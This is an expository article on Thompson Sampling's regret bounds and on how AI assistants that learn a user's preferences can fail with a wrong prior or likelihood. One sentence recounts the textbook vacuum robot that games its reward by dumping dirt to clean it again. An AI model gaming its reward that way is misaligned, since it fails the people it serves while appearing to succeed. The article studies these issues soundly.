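# Thompson Sampling's regret guarantee and AI agents that learn human preferences from a wrong prior

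## Bandits, priors and agents that learn what people want

Thompson Sampling, also called posterior sampling, is a method for repeatedly choosing among actions of uncertain value. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates its beliefs on the result. The method goes back to the medical problem of dividing patients between two treatments when treating patients is the only way to learn which works better. In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) developed ways to evaluate this likelihood from small samples, so that early results could help in planning further research.

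Few people used Thompson sampling in the twentieth century. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) traces its return to experiments around 2010, in which it often matched or beat the standard alternatives. Companies now use it to place advertisements and recommend products. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) later proved that for any prior beliefs, the method's average loss over n rounds with K actions is at most 14√(nK).

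Thompson sampling appeals to people building AI assistants. Like a bandit algorithm, an assistant that does not know what its user wants must choose among actions of uncertain value, and it can learn only by acting and observing what happens.

### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces K machines with different average payouts, knows none of the averages, and has n pulls. The machines can stand for headlines on a news site or treatments in a clinic. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which each action gives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that action's fixed distribution. The agent sees only the reward of the action it took.

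An environment θ is a full specification of how every action is rewarded, and θ* is the true environment. The mean reward of action a in environment θ is μ(a, θ). An action's gap, Δ, is the difference between the best mean reward and its own.

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate so far, can settle on a bad action and never recover. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The agent starts by estimating all three at 0.5. If it tries the 0.7 action first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so it keeps choosing the worst action. More data move the estimate towards 0.7, which is accurate but still higher than 0.5, so the agent has no reason to switch. For as long as it runs, it loses 0.2 per round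 on average compared with the best action.

So the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse to find out whether it is. Exploring at random is wasteful because the agent tries actions that are almost certainly bad as often as actions it knows little about. To explore more efficiently, the agent needs to track how uncertain it is about each action.

### Priors, posteriors and Thompson Sampling

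Bayesian statistics supplies that record. The agent starts with a prior π₀, a probability distribution over environments that expresses what it believes before it has any data. It also needs a likelihood, a model of how probable each observation would be in each environment. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the agent's distribution after seeing the data:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(data, if θ were true) ÷ C

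where C is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can apply the rule one observation at a time, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next round.

A Thompson Sampling agent starts round t with a posterior πₜ. It draws a single θ from πₜ, takes the action with the highest mean reward under that θ, and observes the reward. It then applies Bayes' rule to get the next posterior and discards the draw.

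The arithmetic is easiest when every reward is either 1 (success) or 0 (failure). Suppose an agent has two actions with unknown success rates and a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This prior is called Beta(1, 1) and belongs to a family of distributions on that interval. In the first round, the agent draws a rate for each action, say 0.67 for action 1 and 0.41 for action 2. It takes action 1 because its draw is higher, and in this example the action succeeds.

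The update after a success multiplies the prior density, which is 1 at every rate x, by the probability of a success at that rate, which is x. The product is x. The area under that line between 0 and 1 is ½, so dividing by ½ gives a posterior density of 2x. This is Beta(2, 1), which favours high rates and has mean 2/3. A failure would have given 2(1 − x), or Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3. In general, a success adds one to the first number, a failure adds one to the second, and the curve for the other action stays the same.

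In round two, a greedy agent would always take action 1, because the mean of its curve is 2/3 and the mean for action 2 is 1/2. A Thompson Sampling agent draws again, from the curve 2x for action 1 and from the flat curve for action 2. The draw for action 1 is larger with probability 2/3, the integral of 2x · x from 0 to 1, so the agent tries action 2 one time in three.

That 2/3 is also the posterior probability that action 1 is the better one. In general, Thompson Sampling chooses each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent that has seen 600 successes in 1,000 tries of one action, 400 in 1,000 of another and 2 in 5 of a third. The method picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, respectively. The second and third actions have similar success rates, but the third could still be the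 best because it has been tried only five times, while a thousand tries almost rule that out for the second.

In this example the agent learns about each action separately, but a single hypothesis can also describe all the actions at once, so that a reward from one changes the agent's beliefs about the rest. Bubeck and Liu were interested in priors over such hypotheses, and a prior over a person's values will nearly always be of this kind. For example, evidence that somebody hates interruptions bears on every action that involves interrupting them.

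### An assistant that is unsure what its user wants

The usual way to build a machine that pursues a goal is to write the goal down and have the machine optimize it, but people write goals down badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt and so does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

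They propose leaving the robot uncertain about its goal. A person and a robot play a cooperative game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. The robot holds a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches and acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies needs no record of the past beyond this distribution and the current state of the world. Researchers now call such setups assistance games.

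Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce responses that human raters score highly. They argue that training for highly rated single responses discourages a model from hedging or asking what the user meant, whereas an assistant that tracks its uncertainty benefits from resolving it. They built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing which of more than 10^400 possible plans the player is following. A simulated player needed about 158 building actions with the assistant's help and about 200 alone. This assistant chooses its moves by searching ahead. Thompson Sampling needs much less computation to act on the same kind of uncertainty: the agent draws one guess about what the person wants and acts on it for a round.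 The guess can also be a reward model, the learned scoring function that developers use to train language models, drawn from a distribution over such models.

The example used throughout is an assistant that can act for one person in K = 10 ways. These might be ways of handling her correspondence, from answering everything immediately to drafting replies and waiting for her approval. Each way is worth between 0 and 1 to her, and the assistant acts n = 10,000 times. Its prior π₀ is a probability distribution over what she might value, and θ* is what she actually values. To begin with, we assume that her values stay fixed and that after each action the assistant observes a noisy reward whose average is the action's true worth to her.

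The closest published model, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), is harder for the assistant. It also uses rewards between 0 and 1 and lets the assistant see only the reward of what the two players actually did, but the person's preference can change every round and the assistant has to infer it from her actions. The guarantee needs no prior because it covers every sequence of preferences fixed before play begins. However, its benchmark is only 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned.

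### Two kinds of regret

Regret measures how much an agent loses by having to learn. It is the expected reward the agent gives up, summed over all rounds, compared with always taking the best action. In one fixed environment θ, with aₜ for the action in round t, the individual regret is

Rₙ(θ) = E[ Σₜ ( maxₐ μ(a, θ) − μ(aₜ, θ) ) ]

where E is the average over the randomness in the rewards and in the agent's own draws. Many authors call this frequentist regret. Bayesian regret takes the further step of averaging over environments, each with its prior probability as its weight:

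BRₙ = Σ π₀(θ) · Rₙ(θ), summed over all environments θ.

Because Bayesian regret is averaged over the prior, it can be low even when regret is high under an unlikely hypothesis. For example, suppose an assistant has only two hypotheses about its user. Under θ₁, she values action 1 at 0.8 and the other nine actions at 0.3. Under θ₂, she values action 2 at 0.8 and the other nine at 0.3. The prior puts 99 percent on θ₁ and 1 percent on θ₂. Suppose also that the assistant never learns and takes action 1 in all 10,000 rounds. If θ₁ is true, its regret is 0. If θ₂ is true, it loses 0.5 in every round and its regret is 5,000. Its Bayesian regret is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 50.

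A user whose values are θ₂ gets 3,000 units of value out of a possible 8,000, even though the assistant's Bayesian regret of 50 over 10,000 rounds looks very good. Thompson Sampling would learn far faster than this assistant, but Bayesian regret is an average over the prior for every algorithm, so a bound on BRₙ limits the loss in θ₂ only after that loss is multiplied by its 1 percent weight.

It therefore matters where the prior's weights come from. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, chance draws the person's reward function from a known distribution, and the robot uses that distribution as its prior. Later papers keep this assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) lets both players know the prior, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the prior over the person's utility function and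 the amount of noise in her choices common knowledge. The assumption is reasonable in a game but strange as a belief about an actual user, because nobody drew her values from a developer's distribution. Slivkins uses the term "fake prior" for a prior that is only a setting of the algorithm and doesn't describe a real random draw.

### Three ways for the assistant to be wrong

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and an assistant can go wrong in either factor.

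The prior may give the user's actual values, θ*, a positive but very small probability. Evidence can correct this, but only if the assistant takes actions that produce it. For example, if the prior favours a single rival over θ* by a million to one, twenty observations that are each twice as probable under θ* as under the rival bring the odds to about even, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

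The prior may instead exclude the truth. For example, the assistant's hypotheses about the correspondence may differ only in how much speed the user wants, when in fact she wants to see each reply before it goes out. The true environment then has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies that zero by a likelihood. The probabilities of the remaining hypotheses still add up to 1, so the assistant can become very confident in one of them.

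The likelihood may also be wrong. Suppose the assistant no longer observes the reward itself. It sees only whether the user clicks "fine", and assumes that the probability of a click equals the action's value to her. Out of politeness, she clicks "fine" 80 percent of the time for an action worth 0.3. The assistant starts from a flat prior, which allows for a value of 0.3, but after 1,000 rounds with 800 clicks its posterior is Beta(801, 201), a narrow peak close to 0.8. More data make matters worse by making the assistant more confident in the wrong value.

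Assistance games offer many chances to make this last mistake. Many methods for inferring goals assume that a person acts as an expert would if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that people who want the robot to learn often do better to break that assumption by giving a demonstration that achieves less but teaches the robot more, and they warned designers to expect this. Laidlaw and colleagues name the need for an accurate model of human behaviour as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games.

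The distinction between a false likelihood and a prior that excludes the truth depends partly on what counts as the environment. If it includes the user's clicking habits as well as her values, an assistant with the wrong model of her clicks has excluded the true environment. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Adding more reward functions to the prior would not help the assistant with the polite user.

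Bubeck and Liu's bound holds for any prior, so a user whose values the developers misjudged could easily think it protects her. Does it, and does the answer depend on whether the assistant underweighted her values, left them out, or misread what she did?

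## What the √(nK) bound promises and where its proof uses the prior

Bubeck and Liu bound Bayesian regret, so their theorem does not cover a user whose values the developers misjudged. The proof uses the prior in only one step, which shows what goes wrong for such a user.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 of Bubeck and Liu's paper covers every prior π₀ over reward distributions on [0, 1]. For each such prior, Thompson Sampling satisfies

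BRₙ ≤ 14√(nK).

The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- Chance draws θ from π₀ before the first round, and θ then stays fixed for all n rounds.
- The agent knows π₀ and uses it as its prior.
- Given θ, the rewards of each action are independent draws from one distribution on [0, 1].
- The agent sees the reward of every action it takes.
- The agent samples from the exact posterior, so its likelihood has to be correct too.

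The bound doesn't require the actions to be independent under the prior. When they are, a rule Gittins published in 1979 gives an optimal strategy that is fairly easy to compute. When the prior links the actions, as a prior over a person's values does, computing the optimal strategy seems hopeless, so Bubeck and Liu wanted a guarantee for Thompson Sampling instead.

The √(nK) bound can hold for all priors only because rewards are limited, since a single try could otherwise add any amount to the regret. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies a bandit whose rewards have no upper or lower limit, and its bound on Bayesian regret contains a term that grows with the spread of the prior. The term comes from the early rounds, when the agent may try a very bad action. With rewards in [0, 1], one try adds at most 1 to the regret. Developers can rescale rewards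 from a wider range, say 0 to R, but in the original units the bound is then 14R√(nK).

### What "prior-free" means

Bubeck and Liu model the term "prior-free" on "distribution-free", which describes a bound that holds in every environment. A prior-free bound holds for every prior, but it is still a bound on Bayesian regret.

It helps to separate two roles that π₀ plays. Write L(p, q) for the average regret when chance draws θ from p and the agent uses q as its prior. The theorem is

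L(π₀, π₀) ≤ 14√(nK) for every π₀.

In the theorem, changing π₀ changes both the agent's beliefs and the distribution of environments. To cover the misjudged user, the theorem would have to bound L(p, π₀), where p puts all its weight on her actual values θ*. It does so directly only if π₀ also puts all its weight on θ*.

The theorem holds for any prior, including one that is certain of θ*, but an assistant with that prior already knows what its user values and has no regret anyway. In general, the theorem shows that a Thompson Sampling agent's expected regret, calculated from the agent's own beliefs, is at most 14√(nK). This holds whether the agent's beliefs about its user are accurate or absurd.

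Bubeck and Liu's introduction makes the misreading easy because they say they are interested in agents with a "hand-tuned prior distribution", which sounds like a prior that a developer has chosen and may have got wrong. Bubeck and Sellke (2019) are more explicit in *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, where they emphasize that their agent "assumes access to the true prior distribution" and that their guarantees are averages over that prior. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) also explicitly lists a correct prior among its assumptions.

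Some regret bounds for Thompson Sampling hold in every fixed environment, but only for particular priors. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), Agrawal and Goyal proved that individual regret grows no faster than √(nK log n) when the agent starts with a separate flat prior for each action. Slivkins gives the same rate for separate Gaussian priors. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), these priors, which are "fake" in Slivkins's sense, work because they are spread out enough for the agent to try each action sufficiently often. A developer who replaces the flat prior with detailed beliefs about users loses this guarantee and keeps only the bound on regret averaged over the new prior.

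### The proof in three steps

The proof compares the true value of each action with an index, which is an optimistic estimate of that value. Suppose that before round t the agent has tried action a s times, with an average reward of m. The index of a is

Bₜ(a) = m + √( log₊( n/(Ks) ) / s ),

where log₊ is the natural logarithm, or 0 if the logarithm would be negative. With K = 10 and n = 10,000, the bonus on top of the average is about 0.68 after 10 tries, 0.15 after 100, and 0 from 1,000 tries onwards.

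This index appears only in the proof, which could use any function of the history, and Thompson Sampling never computes it. For an untried action the formula divides by zero, so we cap the index at 1, the highest possible reward. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) puts the same cap on a slightly different index. Here the cap adds at most K to the total, and the final rounding covers this addition.

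Step 1, which Bubeck and Liu take from Russo and Van Roy, replaces the index of the best action with the index of the chosen one. Given the history, the true θ and the agent's draw θ⁽ᵗ⁾ have the same distribution, namely the posterior. Let a* be the best action under θ. The chosen action aₜ is the best one under θ⁽ᵗ⁾, so given the history, a* and aₜ also have the same distribution. The indices depend only on the history, and therefore

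E[ Bₜ(a*) ] = E[ Bₜ(aₜ) ].

For example, suppose the posterior gives action 1 a 0.7 probability of being the best and action 2 a 0.3 probability, and their indices are 0.8 and 0.9. Thompson Sampling chooses the actions with those probabilities, so the average index of the chosen action is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83. If θ really is a draw from π₀, action 1 is the best in 70 percent of the cases that lead to this history and action 2 in the other 30 percent, so the average index of the best action is also 0.83.

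Because the two averages are equal, we can subtract one and add the other without changing the expected loss in a round:

E[ μ(a*, θ) − μ(aₜ, θ) ] = E[ μ(a*, θ) − Bₜ(a*) ] + E[ Bₜ(aₜ) − μ(aₜ, θ) ].

The loss on the right-hand side is now how much the index underestimates the best action plus how much it overestimates the chosen one.

Step 2 limits the underestimates. The index is optimistic, so it rarely falls far below the true value. Bubeck and Liu allow for a shortfall of 2√(K/n) in every round and add up the probabilities of larger shortfalls, using an inequality from earlier work on the MOSS algorithm. The average shortfall is at most 6√(K/n) per round, or 6√(nK) over n rounds. In the running example, that is about 0.19 per round and 1,897 in total.

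Step 3 limits the overestimates. They tend to be large only for actions the agent has hardly tried, and each time the agent takes such an action, it gains an observation and the bonus shrinks. Bubeck and Liu therefore replace the sum over rounds with a larger sum, over all K actions and every number of tries from 1 to n. The larger sum doesn't depend on the order in which the agent tried the actions, and it is at most 7.6√(nK), or about 2,403 in the example. Steps 2 and 3 together give 13.6√(nK), which Bubeck and Liu round up to 14√(nK).

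### What a wrong prior leaves over

Steps 2 and 3 do not use π₀. They hold for each fixed θ, even one to which the agent assigns probability zero, and for any way the agent chooses its actions. Only Step 1 requires θ to be drawn from the distribution the agent uses as its prior.

Bubeck and Liu prove Theorem 1 for a correct prior, but we can go through the same steps with a wrong one. Fix the true environment θ*, let a* be its best action, and let the agent start from any prior. The two indices no longer cancel, so their difference stays in the sum:

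Rₙ(θ*) ≤ 14√(nK) + Σₜ E[ Bₜ(a*) − Bₜ(aₜ) ].

Here E averages over the rewards and the agent's draws, with θ* fixed. The extra term is the sum of the expected differences between the index of the truly best action and the index of the action the agent took. It is large when the agent keeps choosing other actions even though the data are consistent with the best action being very good.

In the example with indices 0.8 and 0.9, a user for whom action 2 is best contributes 0.9 − 0.83 = 0.07 to the extra term in that round. A user for whom action 1 is best contributes 0.8 − 0.83 = −0.03. Weighting these contributions by the posterior gives 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.7 × (−0.03) = 0. The extra term therefore vanishes when averaged over the prior, but it can still be large for a single user.

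In extreme cases, the extra term can be larger than the bound. For the user with values θ₂, action 2 is worth 0.8 and every other action 0.3. If the assistant's prior now contains only θ₁, which favours action 1, the assistant takes action 1 in all 10,000 rounds. It never tries action 2, so the index of action 2 stays at 1, while the index of action 1 falls to about 0.3. The extra term is about 6,900. The user's regret is again 5,000, which is more than the theorem's bound of 4,427. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because θ₂ has probability zero under this prior.

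MOSS avoids the problem because it always takes the action with the highest index, so Bₜ(a*) − Bₜ(aₜ) is never positive and the extra term cannot add to the regret. It also has no prior that could be wrong. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) shows that a version of MOSS has regret below (K − 1) + 17√(nK) in every environment with rewards in [0, 1]. For the running example this is about 5,385, somewhat more than Bubeck and Liu's 4,427, but it holds for each user separately. However, MOSS cannot use what developers know about people.

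Step 1 also fails if the likelihood is wrong, because the agent then samples from the wrong posterior even if its prior is right. It fails for the same reason if the agent only approximates its posterior, as most agents with complicated priors have to. Steps 2 and 3 still hold if the agent sees the true rewards.

They fail for the assistant that sees only the polite user's clicks. An index built from those clicks settles near 0.8 for an action worth 0.3 to her. It overestimates that action by about 0.5 for as long as the assistant takes it, so the sum in Step 3 grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Building the index from her true rewards would break Step 1, which needs an index that depends only on what the assistant has observed.

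The theorem's number is not a valid limit on her regret in any of the three cases. If the assistant gave her values too little weight or left them out, the bound changes only by the extra term. Whether that term stays small depends on whether the data lead the agent back to the best action. There is no general answer yet, and *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes Thompson Sampling's behaviour under a misspecified model as still "poorly understood". If the assistant misread her reactions, the proof also no longer applies to her actual rewards.

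### How much the number is worth when the prior is right

Even with a correct prior, 14√(nK) is a loose bound. With K = 10 and n = 10,000, it is about 4,427, and the most the assistant could lose is 10,000. The bound drops below n only when n exceeds 196K, so it gives no information about the first 1,960 rounds with 10 actions, or the first 196,000 with 1,000 actions. With 10 actions, it guarantees an average loss below 0.01 per round only after 19.6 million rounds.

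Bubeck and Liu were mainly interested in how regret grows. They cite Russo and Van Roy's earlier bound as 5√(nK log n), which is about 4,799 in the example. (The revised version of Russo and Van Roy's paper has larger constants, which give about 9,592.) The logarithm comes from Russo and Van Roy's index, which has to be reliable for every action in every round. Its bonus is still 0.24 after 1,000 tries, when the MOSS index's bonus is already zero. Removing the logarithm makes little difference at n = 10,000, and the older bound, as Bubeck and Liu cite it, is smaller below about 2,540 rounds.

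No algorithm can improve on the √(nK) rate for all priors. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, proves this using K environments. In each, one action succeeds slightly more than half the time and the others slightly less, with a gap of about √(K/n), or 3 percentage points in the example. Any agent tries at least one action no more than n/K = 1,000 times, which is too few to detect such a small difference reliably. Averaged over the K environments, every algorithm has regret of at least √(nK)/20, or about 16. Bubeck and Liu's upper bound is 280 times this lower bound.

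Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, closed much of that gap with a different proof. They measure the agent's uncertainty about which action is best by its entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability that action a is best. The entropy is 0 if the agent is certain and log K if all K actions are equally likely to be best. They show that in each round

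(expected regret)² ≤ (K/2) × (expected fall in entropy).

A Thompson Sampling agent can therefore expect a large loss in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot about which action is best. The total expected fall in entropy cannot exceed the entropy H of the prior. Adding up the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

BRₙ ≤ √(nKH/2) ≤ √(nK log K / 2).

For K = 10 and n = 10,000, the last expression is about 339, or 3.4 percent of the maximum loss. That guarantee is much more useful than 4,427, but it depends on the prior in the same way, because its proof also requires the chosen action and the best action to have the same distribution given the history.

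The entropy bound also shrinks as the prior becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. The earlier prior, which puts 99 percent on θ₁ and 1 percent on θ₂, has an entropy of about 0.056, so the bound is about 53. The assistant that never learns has a Bayesian regret of 50, so it satisfies the bound too. Thompson Sampling does much better than that assistant for the θ₂ user in this example, but the bound does not imply this.

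Russo and Van Roy's method also gives a useful bound when there are many actions, if each action's value is a weighted sum of its d features. The bound is then √(nd log K / 2), with d in place of K. With 1,000 actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is about 588, while 14√(nK) exceeds the maximum possible loss.

*Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2019) gives a bound of √(2nK) plus a smaller term that grows with K. It is tighter than √(nK log K / 2) when there are more than about 55 actions and n is large. The proof allows rewards to change from round to round, but for a user whose preferences drift, the agent needs a correct prior over whole sequences of rewards, and the bound measures regret only against the best single action over the whole period.

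| Bound | Value for K = 10, n = 10,000 | Regret it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 5√(nK log n), Russo and Van Roy as cited by Bubeck and Liu | 4,799 | Average over the agent's prior |
| 14√(nK), Bubeck and Liu | 4,427 | Average over the agent's prior |
| √(nK log K / 2), Russo and Van Roy | 339 | Average over the agent's prior |
| √(2nK) plus a smaller term, Zimmert and Lattimore | 447 plus the smaller term | Average over the agent's prior |
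| (K − 1) + 17√(nK), for MOSS, *KL-UCB-switch* | 5,385 | Every fixed environment |

A newer guarantee bounds the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which the agent doesn't take the best action. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson Sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, including the best possible one for an agent that knows the prior. An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof. The average is still over environments drawn from that prior, and the guarantee also requires the actions to be independent under the prior, which rules out most priors over a person's values.

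### Over which distribution is the average taken?

Anyone assessing a preference-learning agent should first check which distribution its regret guarantee averages over. Bubeck and Liu's theorem averages over the prior the agent uses, so the guarantee is useful only to the extent that this prior describes the people the agent will serve.

Suppose a company deploys the assistant to a million people, and its prior matches how values are distributed among them. Drawing θ from π₀ then amounts to picking one of these users at random. If the other assumptions hold, the entropy bound limits the average loss per user to 339 out of 10,000. This guarantees the company a low average loss, but individual users can lose much more. The guarantee implies only that at most a tenth of them lose more than 3,390.

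If the company built its prior from one population and deploys the assistant to another, the average is over the wrong people. The bound then weakens as the mismatch grows, and it gives no guarantee if the new users have values that the prior excludes. If the prior is only the developers' best guess about one person, the bound limits the regret they should expect given that guess. Her actual regret depends on how much weight the guess gave to θ*.

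## The cost of giving the truth too little prior weight

If the assistant's likelihood is right and its prior gives the user's actual values, θ*, a small but nonzero probability p, Bubeck and Liu's bound on Bayesian regret still implies a limit on the assistant's regret with that user. How useful that limit is depends on p and on how long the assistant runs.

### Dividing the bound by p

Regret is never negative, because no action has a higher mean reward than the best one. Bayesian regret is therefore at least as large as the term that θ* contributes to it:

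p · Rₙ(θ*) ≤ BRₙ, and therefore Rₙ(θ*) ≤ BRₙ/p ≤ 14√(nK)/p.

With p = 0.001, K = 10 and n = 10,000, the regret limit is about 4.4 million, although the user can lose at most 10,000. The limit drops below n only when n exceeds 196K/p², or about 2 billion rounds. Russo and Van Roy's information-theoretic bound, √(nK log K / 2), is tighter, and dividing it by p gives a limit that drops below n after about 11.5 million rounds.

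That version assumes the agent starts with no idea which action is best. A prior that gives θ* little weight often concentrates on something else, so its entropy H is low. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, apply the division to the version of the bound that contains H. If the other 99.9 percent of the prior weight is on parameters that share a different best action, H is about 0.0079 instead of log 10 ≈ 2.3, and the bound becomes informative after about 40,000 rounds. For small p, the bound then grows roughly as √(n log(1/p)/p) instead of √n/p.

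Even this limit can be far above the actual loss. In the earlier example, the prior puts 99 percent on θ₁ and 1 percent on θ₂, and the user's values are θ₂. Dividing the entropy bound of 53 by 0.01 gives about 5,300, which is more than the 5,000 she could possibly lose. But Thompson Sampling would learn quickly here. The assistant expects action 1 to be worth 0.8 to her, but it is worth 0.3. If rewards are successes and failures, each try of action 1 shifts the log odds towards θ₂ by 0.58 on average. The prior log odds are 4.6 in favor of θ₁, so the odds are about even after eight rounds, when she has lost about 4 units of value.

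She loses so little because the action the assistant wrongly favours produces evidence against the belief behind it.

### A favoured action that reveals nothing

Liu and Li study what happens without such evidence. Their hard case has two actions and two hypotheses, θ* and a rival. Suppose the assistant can either hold every message for review or answer immediately. Holding succeeds half the time under both hypotheses. Answering immediately succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under θ* and ½ − Δ under the rival. An assistant that believes the rival holds the messages, and it can't learn from the results which hypothesis is true.

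Liu and Li set the gap to Δ = 1/√(8pn). With p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, Δ is about 0.112, so the largest possible loss is nΔ, or about 1,118.

At first the assistant answers immediately about once per thousand rounds, matching its prior probability that doing so is best. Each try yields about 0.1 nat of evidence on average, where a nat is one unit of change in the natural logarithm of the odds. The assistant starts with odds of 999 to 1 against θ*, or 6.9 nats, so reaching even odds takes about 68 tries at the average rate. Tries are very rare at the start and become more frequent as evidence for θ* builds up. Even if every try succeeded, the assistant would need about 2,700 rounds on average to reach even odds, and the user would lose about 300 units in the meantime. Her average loss is larger still because 39 percent of tries fail.

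The general result is a lower bound. If p is at most ½ and n is at least 1/p, Thompson Sampling's regret in the hard case is at least

√(n/p) / (168√2).

In the example, the guaranteed loss is only about 13. The proof counts only the rounds before the posterior probability of θ* has grown by half, from 0.001 to 0.0015. There are at least n/21 of these on average, or about 476, and the proof then divides the loss by four to simplify the algebra. The theorem is useful mainly for showing how the guaranteed loss grows as p shrinks. If p is 100 times smaller, the guaranteed loss in the hardest case is 10 times larger.

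Liu and Li also prove an upper bound with the same rate for every problem with two actions and two hypotheses in which no single observation is more than s times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Regret in these problems is at most 1,490 · s · √(n/p). Here the bound comes to more than 7 million, which is too large to be a useful estimate, but it shows that regret grows no faster than √(n/p) as n rises or p falls.

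When the prior is nearly right, the regret rate is √((1−p)n), again with a matching lower bound. The numerical bounds are much closer together in this case. With p = 0.99 and n = 10,000, the hardest gap is about 0.035, the largest possible loss is about 354, and Thompson Sampling loses between 0.7 and 3.5. The upper bound is 1 percent of the largest possible loss, and it follows because the posterior probability of the truth never falls on average.

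The lower bounds extend to two actions and any countable set of hypotheses, since all the false hypotheses could make the same predictions as the rival. It is not yet known whether the √(n/p) upper bound also extends. In simulations with a fixed gap of 0.05, 10,000 rounds and p between 0.001 and 0.1, average regret rose almost in proportion to √(1/p) with both two and five hypotheses.

### Why the wait is so long

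The proofs use the fact that 1/pₜ is a martingale if θ* is true, where pₜ is the posterior probability of θ* at the start of round t. This means that the expected value of 1/pₜ after the next observation equals its current value.

The reason is a cancellation in Bayes' rule. Let ℓ(x) be the true probability of an observation x, and m(x) the probability the agent gives it, averaged over all its hypotheses. After the agent observes x, the posterior probability of θ* changes from pₜ to pₜ · ℓ(x)/m(x), whose inverse is m(x)/(pₜ · ℓ(x)). To average this inverse over x, we multiply it by ℓ(x) and sum. The ℓ(x) cancels, the m(x) sum to 1, and the result is 1/pₜ.

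In the hard case, 1/pₜ starts at 1,000. If the assistant answers immediately, it succeeds with probability 0.61, and 1/pₜ falls to 635. If it fails, 1/pₜ rises to 1,575. The probability-weighted average is again 1,000.

Here 1/pₜ is also the average number of rounds until the assistant next answers immediately. So the expected wait for each try, calculated before the first round, is 1,000 rounds, whether it is the first try or the fiftieth. In most runs the waits get shorter. But when early tries fail, the assistant avoids answering immediately, which is the only action that could correct it, and the waits become so long that the average doesn't change.

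The truth's probability, pₜ, may stay low for a long time, but the same property makes it unlikely to fall far below its starting value. The probability that pₜ ever falls to a tenth of that value is at most one in ten, and the probability that it falls to a hundredth is at most one in a hundred. This holds for any number of actions and any countable set of hypotheses, as long as the likelihood is right.

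### When the prior is wrong about a whole population

A company that serves many users may want to know how much regret a wrong prior adds on average. It then has to compare the true distribution of users' values with the agent's prior.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the difference by total variation distance, TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of environments. They compare Thompson Sampling with the wrong prior to Thompson Sampling with the right one, and prove that the expected total reward differs by at most

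2n² · TV · B,

where B is the largest possible difference between the mean rewards of two actions. In the running example B is 1. The result requires a correct likelihood but allows any relationship between the actions and any number of them.

In each round, the wrong prior changes the choice of action with probability at most 2 · TV on average. Over n rounds, the two agents therefore diverge with probability at most 2n · TV. Diverging can add up to nB to the regret, and multiplying these two bounds gives the factor of n².

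The loss over n rounds can't exceed nB, so the bound is uninformative once n reaches 1/(2 · TV). For a news site that makes ten recommendations to each visitor, a TV of 0.01 reduces the reward by at most 2 units out of 10. With the same TV, the bound guarantees nothing once there are 50 rounds. For an assistant that runs for 10,000 rounds, the bound is informative only if the TV is below 0.00005.

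Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss can grow as n². They construct two priors for which it is about n² · TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound. The construction needs many more actions than rounds, and n · TV has to be small. An assistant with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds has far fewer actions than rounds, so the lower bound doesn't show that it would lose this much.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, as revised in July 2026, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, instead. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an environment and the probability under the agent's prior, with the average taken over the true distribution. Their bound on average regret per round is

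√(K log K / (2n)) + √(K · KL/2).

The first term is the usual entropy bound divided by n. The second is the penalty for the wrong prior, and it does not depend on n.

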